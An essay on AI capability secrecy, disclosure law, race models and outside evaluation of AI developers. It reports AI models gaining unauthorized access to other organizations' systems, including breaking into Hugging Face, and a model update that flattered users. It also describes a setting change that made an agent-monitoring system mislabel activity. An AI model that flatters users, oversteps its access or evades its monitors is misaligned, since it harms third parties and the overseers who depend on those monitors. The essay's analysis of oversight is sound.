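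Chinese researchers, at least, didn't need the December announcement to become interested in the subject. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report, dated two days before the NSA's warning, by researchers at universities in China and Finland. They said Chinese AI models had helped them find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to resist future computers. The companies' announcement concerned older cryptography, so the report isn't evidence that China has the withheld findings, but it does show that capable people were already using AI to look for flaws in related technologies.

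Adding detail to a warning also helps both defenders and attackers. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) points out that the companies did not say whether their findings affect elliptic curves, the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures. If they had said yes, bitcoin's developers would have known to hurry, but thieves would have known where to look. Saying no would have calmed investors but narrowed the search for everyone else. Withholding the answer would be reasonable if everyone could replace all the older methods in time, but many organizations have to choose which systems to upgrade first.

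### Problems with the comparison

The table can include only secrets that people eventually revealed. If an intelligence agency found a way to break a cipher in 1980 and still uses it, nobody outside the agency can count it as a success for secrecy. GCHQ's discovery would also be missing if the agency had not disclosed it in 1997. The table therefore probably understates how long secrets last.

Undetected theft biases the comparison the other way. The public did not learn until the 1990s that Theodore Hall had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. A developer today might believe its method is still secret when a foreign agency already has a copy, and would then overestimate R.

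Twelve cases are also too few to support a rule, particularly as I have not seen them repeated with the opposite decision.

Nobody knows what Germany would have done with the American graphite measurement. People also remember these cases because they were controversial, so a list of routine secrets might look different.

AI may make the older durations a poor guide. In April 2026, programmers on a security mailing list discussed whether to keep a flaw confidential if a language model had found it, since someone else could ask a similar model a similar question. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Lang (2026) agreed that maintainers should treat such flaws as already public, and wrote that Red Hat, the software company where he works, was seeing duplicate reports. This concern applies most directly to results from models that anyone can use. A result that needs an unreleased model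 and a lot of computing power will probably stay secret longer, at least until other developers have models as good. The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI are adding could also lengthen R for attackers who depend on their models.

AI could also shorten D by writing patches and finding old encryption that organizations have forgotten. So far, as Project Glasswing showed, AI has sped up finding flaws more than fixing them.

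## What secrecy cost in oversight, incentives and legitimacy

Keeping a capability advance secret can give defenders time, but it also has harms that a table of dates doesn't show. People who might have objected don't know there is anything to object to. Companies have less reason to be careful, and can describe ordinary commercial secrets as safety measures. The public lives with risks it hasn't been told about.

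### Errors that outsiders could not catch

Secrecy forced Truman's wartime committee to drop its questions about spending it had found on a plutonium plant. Patients whom doctors injected with plutonium could not complain about reports they had never seen. Secrecy also let technical mistakes last longer. Staff at Oak Ridge stored uranium dangerously because security rules kept the relevant physics from them. Ralph Merkle designed a cipher that was vulnerable to an attack IBM had discovered about fifteen years earlier and kept secret. The California scientists who thought they had found an untreatable toxin withheld its genetic sequence, which made it harder for other laboratories to show they were wrong.

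Outsiders have similar trouble checking AI companies. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* cites an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model that made it flatter its users. OpenAI's tests missed the problem, and the article suggests that outside experts might have caught it, though that is only a guess. A better example from the article is OpenAI's tests of whether its o1-preview model could help someone make a biological weapon. An independent analyst read the published results and could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk, or whether OpenAI could tell. The analyst could notice that the tests were too weak only because OpenAI had published them.

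AI companies usually publish test scores without all the information readers need to interpret them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) examined 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on the test questions can score highly without being very capable.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that oversight needs only a few well-placed people. After Richard Feynman explained the danger at Oak Ridge, the officer in charge agreed to changes within minutes. METR also corrected the impression Anthropic's public risk report gave. But METR needed Anthropic's permission to see the evidence, and could not publish most of what it found most informative.

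### Why hiding progress might make a race safer

The theoretical case for hiding progress from rivals is stronger than the case for hiding it from the public. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

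If the winner's AI works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and each losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0 to 1. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Each cut gives the other teams a reason to cut their own precautions. The model assumes that this continues until no team can do better by changing its safety level.

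The result depends on what the teams know. If they all know one another's abilities, the leader sets its safety level according to its lead over the runner-up. At maximum enmity, a leader whose ability is 0.4 higher than the runner-up's chooses a safety level of 0.4 and has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If it were any more careful, the runner-up could overtake it by taking more risk. If each team knows only its own ability, strong teams expect to be ahead and stay fairly careful, while weak teams take more risk. A weak team can then win only if all the others are weak too.

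The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know nobody's ability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, ability from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, ability from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row the teams are bitter enemies and ability matters more than risk-taking. Publishing everyone's progress then raises the danger from 33 to 42 per cent, which is an argument for secrecy. In the second row the teams are less hostile and can gain a lot by cutting corners, so publishing makes the race safer. Complete ignorance is safest in both rows, but a company can't create it by keeping secrets, because it knows its own results. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

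In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, since a weaker group sometimes makes a discovery first. They call a race decisive if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. If state 1 has a score of k₁ and state 2 has a score of k₂, state 1 wins with probability

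1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where m is the decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, state 1 has a 50 per cent chance when m is 0, about 65 per cent when m is 6, and about 73 per cent when m is 10.

If two states learn each other's abilities, they may find that one is far ahead and compete less, or find that they are close and abandon precautions to get ahead. In the paper's main simulation, where enmity is 0.9 and ability runs from 0 to 1.44, the loss of precautions outweighs the reduced competition only when m is above about 6. Secrecy is therefore safer late in a race over a well-understood technology, and openness is safer earlier, when nobody is sure what will work.

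The paper illustrates this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force thought it was far behind, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 Americans learned that they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviets had 4. Reliable information might have prevented much of that race. But when the Soviet Union openly launched the first satellite, the United States learned that it had a close competitor and sped up its programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it.

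Both models include only the competitors and leave out the voters, regulators and independent researchers who might force a reckless team to slow down, so they can't justify hiding a danger from those people. Rivals may also learn about each other without public disclosure. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat a world where spies defeat all secrecy as one where everyone's abilities are known. If foreign intelligence services and competing companies already know roughly how advanced Anthropic's models are, secrecy leaves the race just as dangerous and mainly keeps the public from finding out.

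*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) accounts for the gap between internal and public models by assuming that rivals see a capability only after a delay. It also assumes that the capability creates no risk during that delay. This is too optimistic, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing.

### Warnings that rivals can read

Companies react to hints about one another's progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. OpenAI started a targeted effort within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough.

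Ding models a laboratory that finds a danger and must decide whether to warn the public. Defenders can use the warning to protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. An advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose, so it stays silent more often. In Ding's numerical example, 18 per cent of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding report it, compared with 28 per cent of the others. The rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings.

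The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible and worrying, because the companies with the most advanced models have the strongest reason to say nothing. Ding finds that a private way to warn defenders would help. In the example, this raises reporting to nearly a third for both kinds of laboratory, and the rival speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race is likely to promote secrecy, which would make public debate about the risks harder. If that is right, the public will be less informed during a race, when companies are taking more risks.

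### Safety as a reason for commercial secrecy

OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever said at the time that competition was the main reason, but readers could not have learned that from the report.

Google DeepMind's commercial motive seems to have been more explicit. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals. Hiding an unflattering comparison mostly protects the company's reputation,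 although keeping a useful method from a competitor might slow a dangerous race.

The transparency index scores each company out of 100 on how much it discloses about building its main model, testing it and tracking its effects. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by four of the index's authors, says that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5.

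Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The researchers changed the criteria in 2025 and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

The companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and how the models affect society. They said more about dangerous capabilities, but often left out details outsiders would need to repeat the tests. One would expect roughly the reverse if fear of misuse explained most of the secrecy. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the environmental information the index covered. Electricity figures might help a competitor estimate a company's computing power, but they would be of very little use to a terrorist.

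Wan and colleagues found that the five big companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored in the middle. They suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. IBM scored 95 and disclosed enough for outside researchers to replicate its training data. Its score shows that a large company can disclose far more than its competitors do and stay in business, but not that a frontier AI developer could safely publish as much, because IBM doesn't make the most capable models.

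### Unpublished safety research

Companies also keep some of their safety research secret. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. Other companies may then waste time repeating that work, or build more powerful models without a precaution that already exists. Customers want reliable products, so a company that knows how to prevent a common failure has a commercial reason not to tell its competitors.

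Makers of self-driving cars have the same incentive. Sandhaus and colleagues reported in 2025 that these companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Nobody has comparable evidence about how often AI companies withhold safety research for that reason. Many results probably go unpublished because they are minor, or because researchers would rather start the next experiment than write a paper.

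Some safety research is also risky to publish. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a way to make AI do what people want. It also made chatbots good enough to sell, and the money paid for more powerful models. Research on how models work internally could have a similar effect. A company that withholds such work might be trying to slow the AI race or protect its profits, and may not be sure which motive matters more.

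This defence doesn't apply to all safety research. If a company finds that a widely used safety test fails to detect deception, other developers need to know, and the finding would not make anyone's models much more capable. A company could send a riskier result to other developers' safety teams without publishing it. A company that refused to share results even privately would find it hard to justify the refusal on safety grounds.

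### Advertising danger

A company can also gain by exaggerating a danger, because a warning about a model advertises it. Sam Altman called Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing", according to Ding. But Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, and Epoch AI later found a real jump in the model's skill at exploiting software flaws.

In Ding's model, publicity could make even true warnings harmful. A laboratory that gains nothing from a warning except a lower risk of an accident will issue one only when the benefit to defenders outweighs the danger of provoking its rival. Outside rewards weaken that restraint. A small reward helps because it persuades laboratories to report dangers they would otherwise have hidden. In Ding's example, however, a large enough reward makes the rival speed up after every warning, so the warnings increase the total risk of an accident.

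Both distortions are harder when outsiders can examine the model, as they could with GPT-2's smaller versions.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

People can't individually refuse the risks of a powerful AI model the way a patient can refuse an operation after hearing its risks, because one person's objection won't stop a company from training the model. The public consents, if at all, through elections, laws and open argument, which work only if people know roughly what they are deciding about. Transformer quotes Daniel Kokotajlo and former White House AI adviser Dean Ball as saying that deliberative regulation "is simply impossible" if the public has no idea what companies are building.

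The consent argument mainly supports disclosing that a capability advance exists. To object to a risk, people need to know that it exists, roughly how large it is and who is handling it, but they seldom need to know the method. A customer can reasonably ask why her bank still uses weak encryption without knowing how to break it. Judge Warren argued much the same about the hydrogen bomb in the *Progressive* case.

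The usual reply is that elected governments may keep secrets on the public's behalf. Voters know their government has spies and military plans, and don't expect to see the details. They can agree to a general rule without knowing every secret it covers. For instance, Congress could pass a law to keep methods of breaking a common type of encryption secret until most people had replaced that encryption. Voters could then judge the law, and a few members of Congress could check how officials applied it.

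I think this is a good defence of some official secrets, but it fits the AI cases poorly. Anthropic and OpenAI discovered the cryptographic weaknesses, and the government learned of them from the companies. No voter chose the people who decided to report them. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) says that knowledge of where internet cryptography fails is becoming "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult. The NSA, one of the agencies involved, could benefit from other people's weak encryption. The public doesn't know what officials advised the companies about disclosure, or whether the companies disagreed.

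The reply is weaker still for people in other countries. A shopkeeper in Brazil may depend on the same cryptography as one in Ohio, but she can't vote for the officials who decide how much to reveal. Her own government could protect her only if somebody told it which systems to replace first. Sharing the attack method with every government would make a leak almost certain. But a government could share a list of the most urgent replacements more widely than the method, even though the list would contain some clues.

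Foreign researchers also lose access to work they could help check. The clearance rules the NSA was reportedly considering could shut them out of sensitive research at AI companies, much as the June order on Claude Fable 5 shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees. Such restrictions may protect some secrets, but they also exclude experts like the two Belgians who designed AES, the cipher the American government uses to protect its own secrets.

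### Secrets that outlast their reasons

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in a 1989 essay, *The Weapon of Openness*, that secrecy can work well in an emergency but works badly as a routine practice. People who start a secret project bring the habits of open science with them, and the emergency gives them a reason to behave well. This could explain how the Manhattan Project succeeded despite its secrecy. Over time, however, they find it harder to bring in outsiders to settle technical disputes, so the more powerful side tends to win, and mistakes survive when important people are attached to them.

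Kantrowitz gave few examples, and it isn't clear that secret organizations keep getting worse. The NSA has worked in secret for decades and remained very good at cryptography. But outsiders might not hear about its failures, so its record doesn't settle the question.

There is better evidence that individual secrets can be kept after the reasons for them no longer apply. The fuller report on the plutonium injections was not available to the public until 1971, and GCHQ kept its work on public-key cryptography secret for two decades after academics published the same ideas.

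Other secrets ended fairly quickly. American physicists published their withheld papers within a year of the war's end, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model after nine months. In both cases, the people withholding the work had a reason to publish it. The physicists wanted credit for their discoveries, and OpenAI had announced a staged release. The officials who held the plutonium reports had no such reason to release them and feared lawsuits if they did.

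Researchers usually want credit for their results, which could push a company to publish, but the company may want to keep its advantage for as long as it can. Once everyone has replaced the weak cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI will no longer have their main safety reason for hiding how their models found the weaknesses, but they may still want to keep the methods from competitors.

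## Ways to withhold details and still be held to account

An AI developer is less likely to keep a secret longer than necessary if someone outside the company knows about it and can object. Governments have begun to arrange this by having developers report to officials in confidence and publish a shorter account for the public.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so the public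 will mostly have to rely on an anonymized annual summary.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must tell EU officials how they use each model, including to develop and evaluate other models. These companies must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, neither the Californian law nor the EU Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal models, or how much of that information should be public.

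SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. This is a good rule, but it lets developers redact trade secrets without a safety reason. The EU Code also lets companies leave sensitive commercial information out of what they publish.

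SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who report a specific and substantial danger to California's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers, but it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A mathematician who thought her company was hiding a discovery for commercial reasons would probably have to look to other laws for protection. SB 53 also does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper. The EU Code considers it part of a healthy safety culture to protect workers who take their concerns to the authorities.

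These rules would probably have required companies to tell the public very little about the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December. The rules cover dangers that models pose and incidents that models cause, and a mathematical discovery that has hurt nobody does not clearly count as either. A company might mention the discovery in a confidential summary, but the emergency agency that receives it may not have anyone who can assess the discovery.

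SB 53 also lets each company write its own framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including violations of that framework. That gives companies a reason to promise little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility. Calvin also criticized a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

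The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary and carries no penalties. A company that broke it would risk its reputation and perhaps some goodwill in Washington. Calvin complained that Anthropic said after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better. A company that believes this has a reason to abandon a voluntary promise as soon as keeping it would mean losing its lead.

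### Reporting on internal models

Charnock and colleagues try to fill the gap in the laws with a list of questions for developers, in four categories. Each category has its own risks:

| Category | What a developer might disclose | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, and how well they do on tests of AI research | Rivals learn that a new model is coming, or speed up their own research |
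| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work unsupervised, and how much of their work people check | Competitors copy the company's methods, or the public objects to weak supervision |
| Safety measures | How the company monitors its models and has tested its safeguards | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn how to get around the safeguards |
| Governance | Which uses it bans, who has access, and how staff report problems | Bad practices embarrass the company, or it avoids looking for them |

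The risks in the governance row are mostly to the company's reputation, which is a poor reason for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues add the risk that a company with mediocre practices could cite a competitor's worse ones as an excuse not to improve. The safety row contains the best reasons to withhold detail, though the risk varies there too. Describing how a company trains a model to behave well seldom reveals a specific weakness, but describing the system that monitors for bad behaviour might.

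If a company is willing to answer only a few questions, Charnock and colleagues would have it explain:

- which worrying behaviours it watches for, and what it will do if it sees them;
- broadly, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models;
- what safety measures apply to the internal models;
- what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

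The question about abilities matters most for capability advances. A company could answer it by saying that an unreleased model is much better at hacking than its public ones, without describing how it trained the model or naming any flaws the model had found. Charnock and colleagues want an update every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly.

Outsiders would still have trouble checking the answers. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. But a company can mislead with a true statement, as Anthropic did when it left out how close it thought it was to its warning threshold.

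*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a July 2026 proposal by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, addresses similar problems in research papers. It includes a four-level disclosure ladder, intended to reconcile openness with information hazards and commercial confidentiality, and a procedure for ruling on claims that something is too hazardous to publish. The ladder gives researchers who can't safely publish everything options between full publication and silence.

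Navaie also checked ten published papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or external testing of its main claim. The sample is very small and only one person assessed it, but the result suggests that publication alone doesn't get safety claims checked. Published work therefore needs someone to check it, just as secret work does.

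### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get roughly the same access as employees to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can protect secrets better than remote testing, because the evaluators can use company computers and leave sensitive material in the building. Other industries already have on-site inspectors. The United States keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present.

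METR carried out the first such assessment of an AI developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. He found that changing one setting made the monitoring system mislabel an agent's activity, which made the system much less likely to check it. METR thought someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have been very unlikely to notice this.

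The prospect of outside review can also lead a company to examine its own conduct more closely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company had searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity and found three cases in which a model gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems. In August, while gathering records to give METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

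The second embedded assessment, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, was more restricted. Evaluators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI but couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from their report except an agreed description of the assessment's scope and terms.

Amodei has since promised evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman has promised employee-like access to OpenAI. How much the public gains will depend on what the evaluators can publish. Charnock and colleagues describe four possibilities: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary of the findings, or a detailed report with the evidence. A bare statement could do harm if people assumed the company had passed. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter.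 The evaluators would control the text, and the company could remove sensitive information but not merely unfavourable findings.

Companies have some legitimate worries. Evaluators may overhear things unrelated to their work, and might later take a job with a competitor. Senior bank examiners in the United States face a one-year ban on working for certain banks they have examined, and AI evaluators could accept a similar ban. A court might also order evaluators to hand over what they found. While assessments remain voluntary, this legal risk falls only on companies that agree to them.

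Critics worry more about the evaluators' weakness. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

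METR's published reviews have been quite critical of Anthropic, so these ties evidently haven't silenced it, though nobody can tell whether they have softened its judgements. The evaluators' lack of authority is a harder problem. Charnock and colleagues found no sign that the March assessment had a formal procedure for evaluators to follow if Anthropic ignored them, although the company acted quickly on some serious findings. They suggest that evaluators report first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and, in particularly serious cases, to the government. Legislators could also make outside review compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, so a company could not simply end the arrangement, although it would still be paying the auditor.

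### What METR learned from Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good test of how much a reader with private access can add. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on unintended goals. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and were not embedded at Anthropic.

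The reviewers' version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

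Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same conclusion for the wrong reason. The reason matters because models keep improving. Good safeguards that keep the risk low may also work on the next model, but if the risk is low because current models aren't capable enough, the next model could raise the risk within months.

Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made only small changes after hearing the company's comments and did not change their conclusions. The public still can't see the examples, but it now knows that they exist and that they made informed readers less confident in Anthropic's monitoring. Existence disclosure can achieve roughly this much when it comes from someone other than the developer.

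METR saw much more evidence for its November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, but could publish less of it. METR had negotiated the right to tell readers when redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive.

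Deeper access can give evaluators a better-informed opinion while leaving the public with less of the evidence behind it. Evaluators can reduce this problem by stating exactly what is withheld. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said it had noted every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Evaluators can also show how their own views changed. When METR (2026) revised its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, it published both versions and a list of the differences.

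### Who should decide

A developer knows the most about its own discovery and can act on the day it is made. It also gains the most from calling a commercial secret a safety measure, and a frank account might embarrass it. Its board is meant to provide some independence, but directors usually have duties to shareholders, and they hear about a discovery from the managers whose decision they are judging.

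A government agency can order a company to keep quiet and can compare the company's discovery with classified information. But an intelligence agency may want to use what it learns, which is one objection to giving the NSA a first look at cryptographic findings. A safety regulator would not have that temptation, but it would have less expertise and might hesitate to reveal a danger it had failed to prevent. Officials may also keep secrets to protect their reputations, as they did with the plutonium experiments on patients.

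A panel of officials, scientists and outsiders would prevent any one group from deciding alone, but experts without a stake are hard to find. When the American biosecurity board considered the bird flu papers, its technical advisers did similar research, and the agency that had paid for the experiments chose the evidence the board saw. A panel on AI discoveries would have to draw on people who work for the AI companies, compete with them, hope to be hired by them or make a living criticizing them. It could also include a few members from hospitals, banks or water companies, who would want to know which systems to replace and wouldn't profit from the method.

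Judges have no financial interest in an AI model, and they can require each side to answer the other's evidence. But they do have an interest in avoiding blame, and a judge will be remembered for allowing a publication that leads to a disaster, while hardly anyone will notice if she suppresses something harmless. She would also depend on experts chosen by the parties, as Judge Warren did in the *Progressive* case. A court can act only if somebody sues, and when a company and the government both want secrecy, as they apparently do with the withheld cryptographic methods, nobody who knows the details has a reason to bring a case.

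Dividing the decision could address these weaknesses. A developer could withhold a dangerous method immediately, because nobody else can act as quickly, but would need a panel's agreement to keep withholding it after a few months. Evaluators inside the company could tell the panel about discoveries the company failed to report. A court could hear disputes among the panel, the company and the government.

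### Expiry dates, records, reasons and appeals

An expiry date ends secrecy unless somebody extends it. A fixed date works well for a software flaw but less well for a weakness in widely used cryptography, because nobody knows exactly when most users will have switched to new methods. A developer could instead promise to publish once a stated share of important systems had switched, and to explain any delay by a set date. Renewal could become routine, so whoever grants extensions should have to see new evidence each time, and an extension should probably require more votes than the original decision did.

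A public record that something is being withheld gives people a chance to ask about it, but rivals can also use it to work out where to look. The entry could be vague at first, for example "a result in cryptography, withheld since October", and become more specific as defenders make progress. If even that would reveal too much, the developer could give the panel a sealed, dated description and publish a hash of it, as Anthropic did for software flaws. The record would also let outsiders see how many discoveries each company was withholding and for how long.

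A developer's stated reason for withholding details has to be specific enough for someone to dispute. "National security" or "safety" would fit nearly anything. A useful explanation would cover who could misuse the information, what else they would need to do so, and what defenders are doing in the meantime. The developer should also have to declare any commercial motive. SB 53's rule on describing redactions is a start, but it applies only to documents the law requires developers to publish, and a developer that never mentions a discovery has no redaction to describe. An outside evaluator who has seen the unredacted material could check whether it supports the stated reason.

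People can appeal against secrecy only if they know that something is being withheld. The 1981 scheme for reviewing cryptography papers let authors appeal to a panel, but someone who makes a secret discovery today is often an employee whose company wants it kept secret. Employees and evaluators should be able to appeal without losing their jobs or their access. People who run important systems should also be able to appeal if they believe a missing detail is preventing them from protecting themselves.

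Most of the public could not take part, so the panel could appoint someone with full access to argue for disclosure in every case. Similarly, the American court that approves surveillance for intelligence agencies can appoint outside lawyers to argue for privacy and civil liberties in cases the public never hears about. The advocate would sometimes rightly lose, but the people asking for secrecy would have to answer an informed opponent.
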